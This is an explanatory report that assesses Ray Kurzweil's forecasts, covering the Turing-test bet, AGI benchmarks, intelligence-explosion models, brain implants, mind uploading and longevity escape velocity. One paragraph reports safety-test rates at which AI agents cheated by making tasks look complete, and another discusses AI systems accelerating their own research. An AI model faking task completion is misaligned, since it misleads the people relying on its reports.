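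If three judges each had an independent 73 per cent chance of taking the machine for a person, it would fool at least two of them, and so meet the first condition of the bet, in 82 per cent of trials. It is doubtful whether the machine could keep up that rate for two hours. A typical conversation in the experiment had eight messages in just over four minutes. At the same pace, two hours would allow about 230 messages, giving a skilled judge many more chances to catch a contradiction or ask something only a machine would find easy.

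The bet was still open in December 2026, and no machine had yet passed under these rules. Kurzweil or a committee member can call for a session before the final one in 2029 but must find the money for it. On Metaculus, the forecasting site that published *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), 524 forecasters at one point gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning.

### Expertise in thousands of fields

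By 2026 Kurzweil was defining AGI as expertise across thousands of fields, which differs from the older test of passing for a person. No human has expertise that broad, and seeming human requires no special expertise. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil noted that a machine would have to hide many of its abilities to pass, because the judges would recognize it if it instantly solved any mathematical problem. A machine could therefore meet the newer definition but fail the older test, or pass the test by imitating a shy teenager while having little expertise.

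In mathematics, machines have surpassed most experts. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". The same month, mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. These results contradict the idea that trained networks can only repeat what people already know.

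Mathematics is unusually favourable to machines because a computer can check every step of a proof. Most professional work can't be checked this way. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how well AI agents do such work, using 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay in areas such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken more than 11 hours. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good.

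In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Common failures included damaged files, missing parts and poor-quality work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent by November 2026, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Despite this gain, the best model still failed on more than half of the projects. The index also leaves out physical work and any work that requires talking to the client or working in a team.

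AI agents are also weak at research without a clearly defined goal. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions that researchers had already investigated in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

Agents also cheat, for example by making a task look complete when it isn't. The security company Gray Swan reported in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) that, across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. These are safety tests, so the rates in ordinary work may differ.

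The best machines of late 2026 may already be close to Kurzweil's definition if expertise means answering the questions an expert can answer. But if it means doing an expert's job without supervision, they have three years to learn to do the projects they still fail and the kinds of work the index does not cover.

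## The intelligence explosion

Machines that can do expert work in general can also do AI research, and their discoveries make the next machines better researchers. Kurzweil's dates don't depend on this recursive self-improvement, but if an intelligence explosion came soon after 2029, his date of 2045 for the singularity would be much too late.

### From Good to Chalmers

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine, which would outdo people at every intellectual activity, could also design better machines than they can. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early.

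"Unquestionably" is too strong. The argument shows that the first ultraintelligent machine could improve on human designs, but not that the next machine could improve on the first by as much or as quickly.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the missing steps. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

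1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he claims far less in this argument than Kurzweil does in his forecast. He said in 2010 that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years.

He gave two main arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster. The performance of trained networks in 2026 is better evidence for the premise than either argument.

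The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same weakness, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Machine learning is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. The leading systems of 2026 came from machine learning, which makes this premise more convincing than it was in 2010.

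The third premise rests on repetition. If people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, and each machine builds another 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the 49th machine is over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first. This requires gains in intelligence to bring proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument. If the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, even an endless series of machines ends up only about 21 per cent above human intelligence.

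Chalmers defended the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He argued that Turing could design a computer, while an average person could design nothing important, because of a relatively small difference in design ability. Thorstad objected that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries remained. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example does not show that design ability rises with intelligence. Both objections are sound. The example can support proportional gains at one moment, but the argument depends on those gains continuing for dozens of generations.

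Chalmers made every premise conditional on nothing stopping intelligent systems from using their abilities. War or a shortage of resources could stop them, but he thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to continue. When he raised this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not block the research, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. Some politicians now want to try to block it. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) mentions a bill to ban self-improving AI that the US congressman Ro Khanna announced in September.

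### A model of self-improvement

A simple equation shows what the proportionality thesis has to deliver. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the version that economists commonly use:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the capability of the AI systems doing the research. The exponent r describes how strongly the rate of improvement depends on A, and k covers everything else that affects that rate, such as the supply of computing power. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

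In the table, A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year, so capability initially grows at 50 per cent a year in all three cases.

| Capability reached | r = ½ (fizzles out) | r = 1 (exponential) | r = 2 (explodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 1 year |
| 4 | 4 years | 2.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 8 | 7.3 years | 4.2 years | 1.75 years |
| 16 | 12 years | 5.5 years | 1.88 years |
| 1,000 | 122 years | 13.8 years | 1.998 years |

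With r at ½, the solution is A = (1 + t/4)². Capability keeps rising, but after ten years it is growing by only 14 per cent a year. With r at 1, which corresponds to proportional gains with every generation taking equally long, A = e^(t/2) and capability doubles every 1.4 years. With r at 2, A = 1/(1 − t/2), which is hyperbolic and reaches infinity after two years. An explosion in the mathematical sense requires r greater than 1.

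Economists split r into parts to study separately. In one standard model, new ideas arrive at a rate proportional to L^λ · A^(1−β), where L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The faster ideas become harder to find, the larger the exponent β. If AI does all the research, L = CA, where C is the available computing power and A is the AI's efficiency. With C constant, r is 1 + λ − β, and growth explodes if λ is greater than β. Ord points out that because A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the number of equally able researchers, not in the intelligence of each one.

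### Do ideas become too hard to find?

Thorstad argues that research gets harder once the easy discoveries have been made, as fishing in a pond does once the easy fish are caught. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Moore's law held for computer chips from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry increased its research effort about eighteenfold.

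Machines would also find each discovery harder than the last, since the difficulty lies in the problem rather than the researcher. But drugs and crops are poor comparisons in one respect, because a new drug does not add to the supply of drug researchers. In a self-improvement loop, each discovery adds research labour, and the question is whether it adds enough to make the next, harder discovery.

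Thorstad's figure for chips allows a rough test. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-millionfold over those 43 years, while the research effort needed to sustain that pace rose eighteenfold. If doubling the number of transistors had also doubled the supply of research labour, that supply would have grown far more than needed. In the formula, β is then about a fifth of λ, which puts r above 1.

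The same calculation weakens part of Thorstad's case against Nick Bostrom. In 2014 Bostrom used a model with r = 2, reasoning that computing had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad is right that effort was not constant, but correcting for that lowers r only to about 1.8, assuming researchers never duplicate each other's work. Duplication would lower r further, but not below 1.

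To bring r below 1, Thorstad also has to argue that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power produced at best linear gains in performance. If a million times the computing power makes a researcher only somewhat smarter, each round of improvement will be smaller than the last.

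However, more computing power can run more copies of the same researcher, and the number of copies does rise in proportion to computing power. The disagreement is therefore largely about λ, or how much a million equally clever researchers can achieve that a thousand cannot. Nobody has measured λ for AI research.

### Experiments, factories and the length of a cycle

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot speed up, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that improves algorithms, is a small example. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, AlphaEvolve sped up a key component of Gemini by 23 per cent in 2025. Google said this cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

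Ord reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the time needed to go once round the loop, which he calls the generation time. The equation above treats improvement as continuous, but a real system improves in steps. A finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity, so capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the steps shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into the time available. This would happen if they lasted 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on, but not if they lasted 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, because the sum of the second series grows without limit.

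Real generation times vary enormously. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds. Better methods for the main stage of training take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements early if nothing else changes, because each loop affects only a small part of the system.

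Suppose that each step doubles the speed of the researchers, so that successive steps take two years, one year and six months, but no step can take less than three months. Capability rises sixteenfold in the first three years and nine months. After that it grows sixteenfold every year, which is extremely fast but still exponential. Eventually it would level off at a ceiling, perhaps set by physics, by the design of neural networks or by a lack of training data. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms wide. Chalmers replies that evolution is unlikely to have stopped just short of the highest possible intelligence, so even a process with a ceiling could go far beyond people.

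Bottlenecks are therefore a strong argument against infinite growth but a much weaker one against dangerous growth. Thorstad's example allows at most a tenfold speed-up, and Ord uses the same multiple to show how serious a simple speed-up could be, since it would bring a decade of progress every year.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

The equation also assumes that a single number can represent intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, separates intelligence from speed. If a simulated society and its surroundings ran a thousand times faster, the inhabitants would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. Outsiders would see faster minds, but not necessarily more intelligent ones. Vinge made the same point with his example of the dog, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a version from the computer scientist Toby Walsh in which the faster dog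 still loses at chess.

Intelligence might also have a maximum. In noughts and crosses, for example, a player who never makes a mistake cannot improve. Hutter helped develop a general measure that scores an agent from 0 to 1 by how well it achieves goals across all possible environments, with more weight on simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, though no computer could run it. Hutter doubted that people are close to the maximum but could not rule it out.

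Whether growth looks explosive can depend on the scale. If a chess program's score I rises steadily towards a perfect 1, its growth doesn't look explosive. But if its ability is measured as 1/(1 − I), the result rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000 as the score goes from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, and becomes infinite when the program plays perfectly. Ord makes the same point about METR's measure of the length of task an AI agent can complete. An infinite result would mean perfect reliability on that kind of task, but the system could still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

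The chess ratings Thorstad uses as evidence are logarithmic, so a program whose rating rises in a straight line multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by a constant factor each year. Thorstad wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure on which performance improves exponentially. The odds of winning are such a measure, though nothing shows that they track the ability to design better programs.

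Chalmers anticipated the problem and restated the argument without the word "intelligence". His version requires only some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others people care about. He found the link more plausible for science than for happiness. Hutter's objections don't defeat this version, but the explosion could still be confined to certain kinds of work. Recent systems have improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Ord suggests that even unlimited computing power might not produce similar gains where no such check exists.

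### AI's share of AI research in 2026

Anthropic says that AI writes more than 80 per cent of its code. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, adds that the company's developers must check that code line by line because it too often fails. The share of code written by AI is limited evidence about k, the general pace of research, and no evidence about r. If writing code used to take 30 per cent of a project's time and now took none, the project would finish about 1.4 times as fast. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Schlak that the main gap was verification, since a system that cannot tell whether its changes are good may stall after one loop.

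According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speedup. The estimate draws partly on models that Anthropic has not released. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders cannot check the finding that matters most for generation times.

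Google DeepMind's October report on its Gemini 4 Argon model was more cautious. As iXBT describes it, the company surveyed 12 senior staff and found no significant overall acceleration of its research. AI wrote over 75 per cent of production code, but staff handed over only 11.9 per cent of code changes entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5 per cent in April. An internal index based on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30 per cent increase in pace was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

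In November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account to the *Financial Times*. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that he said self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Google's models. He gave no measurements, and Xataka notes that he also credited investments made six or seven months earlier and denied any sudden change. The two accounts may both be right, because new models had come out since the October report and a result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a real speed-up. A gain of 30 per cent would also match the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, although the two organisations used different indexes.

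The METR and DeepMind results concern the growth rate of A. That rate could rise because AI tools give research a single boost, which means a larger k, or because r is above 1, in which case the rate would keep rising as the systems improved. A few months of data are not enough to tell which has happened. Ord warns that even monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 would not show that capability was heading for infinity.

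The formula L = CA assumes that AI can replace human researchers altogether. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did the engineering for two research projects but could not answer the research questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first of six days, never fundamentally changed their approach, and added caveats when reviewers criticised the work. Choosing what to try next is the part of research that a closed loop most needs, and the agents did it badly in these two projects.

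### How this differs from Kurzweil's ascent

Kurzweil holds that computing has been improving itself, with human involvement, for more than a century, and that human-level AI continues this trend. For Good and Chalmers, human-level AI changes the process because research no longer depends on the number and speed of human researchers. The timing of an explosion then depends on when machines take over research and on r, neither of which can be determined from past prices.

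Kurzweil also rejected growth to infinity. Ord found that in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil preferred the equation dA/dt = kA log A, in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of capability. This gives a double exponential, like the curve he had fitted to computer prices. He thought it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

The sixteen-year gap between Kurzweil's two dates, 2029 and 2045, is difficult to explain. If machines match human researchers in 2029 and r is well above 1, the largest changes should come long before 2045. If machines barely affect the pace of chip development, computing price-performance will reach his threshold decades late. To reach it by 2045, price-performance would have to improve about four times as fast from 2029 as it does now. Machine researchers might achieve that, but chip production is one of the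 slowest parts of the feedback loop.

Good expected human intelligence to be "left far behind", whereas Kurzweil expects people to raise their own intelligence along with that of their machines. Chalmers doubted that this would last if brains kept their biological core, because living tissue limits how fast a brain can work. He suspected that enhancing such brains would be at best the first stage of an explosion.

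## Merging with machines and outliving old age

Because living tissue is slow, Kurzweil proposes moving most of a person's thinking out of it. He predicts that by 2045 people will still have brains, but remote computers connected to those brains will do nearly all the thinking. People have to live that long to take part, so he also predicts a date by which medicine will keep pace with ageing.

### From reprogrammed cells to a nonbiological mind

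In his 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted that three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, would merge humans with machines. Genetics would let doctors reprogram cells to prevent disease and slow ageing. Nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, would let people rebuild bodies and brains from parts that outperform the biological ones. By "robotics" he mainly meant AI that matches and then exceeds human intelligence. He considered it the most powerful of the three because it could solve the remaining engineering problems.

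Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s tiny robots will travel through the brain's capillaries and link remote computers to the cortex, the outer layer that people use for language and abstract thought. He told Science Friday that the brain's limited size keeps people from getting smarter. Thinking with the computers' help would feel the same as thinking does now, he said, but the thoughts would be deeper and would appear without any typing.

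Kurzweil expects the mind to become mostly nonbiological because the brain stays the same size while the computing power a person can rent keeps growing. If the rented power starts out equal to the brain's and doubles every year, the brain contributes about a thousandth of the total after ten years and a millionth after twenty. If people first connected their brains to remote computers in 2035, the rented power would have to double every six months to reach Kurzweil's millionfold gain by 2045. People could reach it sooner by renting more machines, but a millionfold increase in computing power is not necessarily a millionfold increase in intelligence.

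By 2026, AI was by far the most advanced of the three technologies. Doctors had begun to treat a few inherited conditions with gene editing, and regulators approved the first such treatment, for sickle cell disease, in late 2023. Nobody had built the robots, and the closest working technology was the surgical brain implant.

### Brain implants in 2026

A brain-computer interface exchanges signals directly with the nervous system. The best-known developer is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Vance reports in *The Merge* that Musk thinks the technology could lead to humans merging with machines, but so far the company has implanted it only in people with severe paralysis. A surgical robot inserts flexible threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the part of the cortex that controls the hands and arms. When the person tries to move a hand, neurons in that area fire, the electrodes pick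 up their electrical pulses, and software translates the pattern into cursor movements.

Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) gives Neuralink's own figures from January. An able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second, where 10 is equivalent to choosing one of 1,024 equally likely targets every second. Several participants using the company's device reached that range, and one exceeded 10 in his first week. Participants typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of ten fingers, each linked to a letter. Neuralink said the device had caused no serious adverse effects.

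The number of patients is still small. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 in November, when the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, which gathers the main evidence for approval. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, may be eligible. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) stresses that the agency has not approved the implant itself. According to the fan site ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, the company had told investors to expect 38 users by the end of 2025, when it had 19, and 117 by the end of 2026.

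Control of a computer is an enormous gain for someone who cannot move. One participant, a medical student, uses the implant for up to 17 hours a day. But Kurzweil wants the link because typing on a phone is slow, and an implant that matches a mouse would not make a healthy person any faster. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology argued in 2024 that better implants might not help either. They estimated that people convey or use around 10 bits of information per second in activities such as typing, speaking and playing video games, although the senses take in about a billion. If the brain causes this limit, a faster connection will not get decisions out any faster, and Kurzweil's plan would have to add to the thinking that produces them.

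Merging with machines requires devices that send signals into the brain as well as read them. Cochlear implants, which more than a million people have received, send sound to the auditory nerve through about 20 electrodes. In an experiment that Live in the Future describes, researchers used electrodes already in one epilepsy patient's brain to detect the intention to step and to deliver the sensation of walking. So far, devices can supply sensations but not thoughts.

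Scale is another problem. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so if each of Neuralink's electrodes recorded one neuron, the implant would record one in 16 million. Reaching even 1 per cent of the cortex would take about 17 doublings in electrode count, or almost one a year until 2045. More threads also do more damage, because each one displaces tissue. In Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, most of the threads pulled back within a month of surgery, leaving about 150 working channels. The company says that after it changed its methods, 18 of the next 20 participants had better signals.

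In November 2026, Neuralink received a patent on a different approach. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) explains that surgeons would lay laboratory-grown neurons on the surface of the cortex. The neurons would grow into the brain, electrodes or a camera would read their activity, and light would send signals back. This could avoid pushing wires into the brain, but a patent does not show that the method works in people.

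### Robots in the bloodstream

Kurzweil's robots could hardly be as small as molecules, because a sensor, a power source and a transmitter would each require many molecules. A robot closer to the size of a blood cell is more plausible. It would have to pass through capillaries about 8 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide without blocking them, find the right neurons, stay there for years and communicate with a computer outside the skull.

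In December 2025, engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan presented what they called the smallest fully programmable autonomous robots. Each is about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, so even its smallest dimension is six times the width of a capillary. It swims, senses temperature and runs on 75 nanowatts from light. A billion machines using that much power would produce 75 watts of heat inside a brain that normally runs on about 20. Robots for the brain would therefore have to be far more efficient as well as smaller.

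Researchers have made much smaller "nanorobots", but most of these are chemical particles with no computer. In 2024 a team in Barcelona reported that self-propelled particles carrying a radioactive drug had shrunk bladder tumours in mice by about 90 per cent. The treatment is promising, but the particles do not exchange information with neurons.

The closest approach to Kurzweil's idea came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November 2025. Deblina Sarkar's team attached microscopic electronic devices to immune cells and injected them into the veins of mice. The cells carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain, where the researchers powered them with near-infrared light to stimulate nearby neurons. The method required no brain surgery, which is also the most attractive feature of Kurzweil's proposal. However, the devices did not read neural activity, and the method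 relied on inflammation to attract the cells.

Kurzweil advises Subsense, a company developing brain-computer interfaces, according to Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). Such a company might need about as long as Neuralink, which took almost eight years to reach its first patient and nearly three more to get permission for a pivotal trial, even though researchers had already tested similar electrodes in people. If a capillary robot had to follow the same path, starting from mouse experiments, it would be unlikely to reach healthy people in the early 2030s.

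### Digital copies of people

Kurzweil also expects people to make digital copies of themselves, by two different methods. One is a chatbot trained on a person's writing. He built one from everything his late father had written and found it "a little bit like talking to him", according to PC Gamer. He plans a "replicant" of himself and thinks everyone will have that option by the late 2020s. Language models can already imitate a writer's style and opinions. But the chatbot has no access to anything the person never recorded, and its ability to imitate their conversation is weak evidence that it has their mind.

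Whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, would copy a particular brain's structure into a computer so that the copy worked as the brain did. In 2025 a consortium of US laboratories published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, with more than 200,000 cells and 523 million connections between neurons. The researchers had to cut the tissue into thousands of thin slices, and the data filled 1,600 terabytes. A human brain is over a million times larger, so a scan at the same resolution would take about 2 billion terabytes. Even then, a wiring map alone does not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning.

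Any upload based on current methods would destroy the brain. Torres (2026) recounts in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that OpenAI's Sam Altman signed up with Nectome, a company that proposed to preserve brains for later uploading. Altman has also used "merge" in a much milder sense, suggesting that it might begin when people become close friends with a chatbot. This kind of merger needs no implant and has already happened for some people, but it would not increase anyone's mental capacity.

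### Would the merged being still be you?

Suppose a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a device that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. Your behaviour stays the same, and presumably you notice nothing. The surgeon replaces another neuron, then another, until your whole brain is artificial. In his 2010 paper, David Chalmers imagined replacing 1 per cent of the brain each month. You are surely the same person at the end of each month as at the start, so you should still be the same person after 100 months.

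Small steps can add up to a large loss, as when someone removes a heap of sand one grain at a time. Unlike the heap, which visibly shrinks, the patient keeps every memory, skill and habit, but consciousness might still fade along the way. Chalmers found such fading implausible because the patient would sincerely describe vivid experiences while having faint ones or none, and would be badly wrong about them with no fault in reasoning.

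Suppose a machine scans your brain harmlessly and builds a working copy. The copy remembers your childhood and insists that it is you. But you are still there, and few people would agree to die the next day because a copy would survive. If the copy is someone else while you are alive, it is hard to see how your death could turn it into you. In that case, destructive uploading would kill you and leave behind a new person with your memories.

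Kurzweil presented both cases in his 2005 book and recognised that they conflict. Gradual replacement and scanning can produce the same artificial brain, yet only gradual replacement seems to preserve the person. He answers that a person is a pattern that persists while its material changes, like the shape of water flowing around rocks in a stream. Living neurons replace most of their molecules within weeks or months, so replacing the neurons with durable parts would continue what the body already does.

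This is a reasonable defence of gradual replacement, but it does not explain why a copy with the same pattern is someone else. For that, Kurzweil also needs the pattern to continue without a break in one place. Even this may not settle every case, because if the surgeon kept all the removed neurons and reassembled them, the brain with the unbroken history and the brain made of the original material would each have some claim to be you. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from puzzles like these that survival is a matter of continuing memories and character, which more than one successor can have, and that identity is not what matters. Someone who agrees with him has much less reason to fear uploading.

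The merger raises a further problem because it is meant to change how people think. The philosopher Susan Schneider, quoted in Fortune, grants for the sake of argument that microchips could replace parts of a conscious brain and leave consciousness intact. She still considers radical enhancement a major risk: "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be ..." This worry is serious on Kurzweil's own view that a person is a pattern. If the old pattern ends up as a millionth of a new one, he has to explain why the old person has grown instead of disappearing.

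One possible explanation is that merging would resemble growing up. A 50-year-old has kept few of the thoughts and abilities they had at five, yet nearly everyone regards them as the same person because the change was gradual and each stage grew out of the last. This comparison supports slow enhancement better than a millionfold expansion within a decade or so. Kurzweil replies in Fortune that expanding how they think is "the definition of humans". That may be true of humanity, but it does not show that any particular human would survive the process. Asking people who had merged would not settle the question, because they would remember their earlier lives and report that they had survived whether or not Schneider is right.

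Disconnecting the brain from the remote part would be more informative. If the remote part could carry on without the brain, it would be much like an upload and raise the same doubts about copies. If it could not, the merged person would still die when the brain did, however much computing power was attached.

The science writer Adam Becker objects to an earlier step in the argument. He thinks brains and computers are too different to combine. A computer can move a file to another machine unchanged, whereas a brain stores what it knows in connections that also do the processing, vary from person to person and change with use. Even so, cochlear implants and Neuralink's software show that very different systems can exchange signals. Becker's objection is more convincing when applied to shared thinking. Engineers can train a program to recognise an intended hand movement because they know which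 movement they asked for, but they have no comparable way to label a half-formed idea. The brain might learn to use signals from a computer, as deaf people learn to interpret a cochlear implant, but nobody has shown that this would work for abstract thought.

### Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045. *Translating Mortality Hazard Ratios into Remaining-Lifespan Measures in Older Adults* shows that an 80-year-old man in Japan, one of the longest-lived countries, has 9.3 years left on average. At ordinary death rates, most men of Kurzweil's age will therefore die before the merger. He takes about 80 pills a day and has chosen to have his body frozen if he dies, but his main hope is to reach longevity escape velocity, when medicine adds at least a year to remaining life expectancy for every year that passes.

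In 2024 Kurzweil told Science Friday that scientific progress was giving people back about four months of life a year, and that this would reach a full year between 2029 and 2035. By June 2026 he put the gain at five months and the date at 2032, according to Business Today (2026). To rise from five months to twelve in six years, the gain has to grow by 16 per cent a year.

The table follows a man who is 65 in 2026 and has 20 years left to live, the Japanese average. Each year he lives leaves him one year fewer, but medical advances add back some of that time. The top row uses a gain of 55 days a year. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) calculated this figure in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* as the average annual gain in male life expectancy across Western Europe in 2018–19.

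| Medicine adds each year | Years left in 2032, at 71 | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| 55 days | 14.9 | Reaches zero at about 88 |
| Five months | 16.5 | Reaches zero at about 99 |
| Five months, growing 16% a year | 17.7 | Stops falling, then rises |

This method slightly overstates the challenge. Japanese men can expect to live another 20.0 years at 65 and another 16.1 at 70. The difference is 3.9 years rather than five because the figure at 70 excludes men who died in between. Between those ages, medicine would need to add only about nine months of life expectancy each year to keep the remaining years constant.

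The British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey used death rates instead. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) explained that a person's risk of dying rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age, over the ages when most people die. If medicine lowered the risk at every age by 10 per cent a year, the two changes would roughly cancel out. Over 20 years, ageing alone multiplies the risk by 6.7. If medicine cuts death rates by 2 per cent a year, the risk still rises 4.5-fold, but with a 10 per cent annual cut it falls slightly.

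De Grey proposed to achieve this by repairing seven kinds of damage that accumulate in the body, and did not expect a single treatment to be enough. If the first therapies extended healthy life by 30 per cent, they would give users about 20 more years in which researchers could develop better ones. He thought the first therapies were at least 25 years away and possibly 100. In a more recent interview with The Good Men Project, he expected escape velocity in the second half of the 2030s, but gave at least a 10 per cent chance that it would take another century.

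Reaching escape velocity would not make anyone immortal, as Kurzweil acknowledges. Accidents and infections would still kill people. In *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026) calculated how long people would live if their risk of death stayed at that of a 30-year-old in Switzerland, about 1 in 2,500 a year. Half the population would still be alive after 1,759 years.

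### Life expectancy and treatments for ageing

During most of the twentieth century, average life expectancy in rich countries rose by about three years a decade, or 3.6 months a year, which is close to Kurzweil's estimate of four months. In 2024, S. Jay Olshansky of the University of Illinois and colleagues tested whether the trend had continued from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that progress had slowed in all of them except South Korea and Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, only 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys born in 2019 would reach 100 at current death rates.

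Gains in life expectancy slow partly because saving a baby can add 80 years to a life, while curing one disease in a 90-year-old may add only a year or two before another disease is fatal. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* gives the study's example that raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require death rates from all causes to fall by 20.3 per cent.

Olshansky's team used life expectancy for a given year, which combines that year's death rates at different ages. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, instead followed people born in the same year, in 23 rich countries. In the leading countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. Using six forecasting methods, the researchers found that this gain would fall by 37 to 52 per cent for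 people born between 1939 and 2000, and that no group would live to 100 on average.

More than half of the slowdown came from ages under five, where few deaths remain to prevent. This matters for Kurzweil's figure of five months, even though the earlier figure is similar, because a fall in infant deaths raises the average lifespan of a new generation but gives no time back to a 65-year-old.

Bonnet and colleagues found more encouraging evidence in 450 regions of Western Europe. Average annual gains in life expectancy fell from about 100 days for men and 72 for women in the 1990s to 55 and 35 in 2018–19, but they held up much better in the longest-lived tenth of regions, at 77 days for men and 44 for women in the 2010s. Rising death rates between the ages of 55 and 74 in parts of Germany, France and elsewhere explain much of the slowdown, so Western Europe has probably not reached a fixed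 biological limit. But even the leading regions would need gains nearly five times as large for men and eight times as large for women to add a full year of life expectancy every year.

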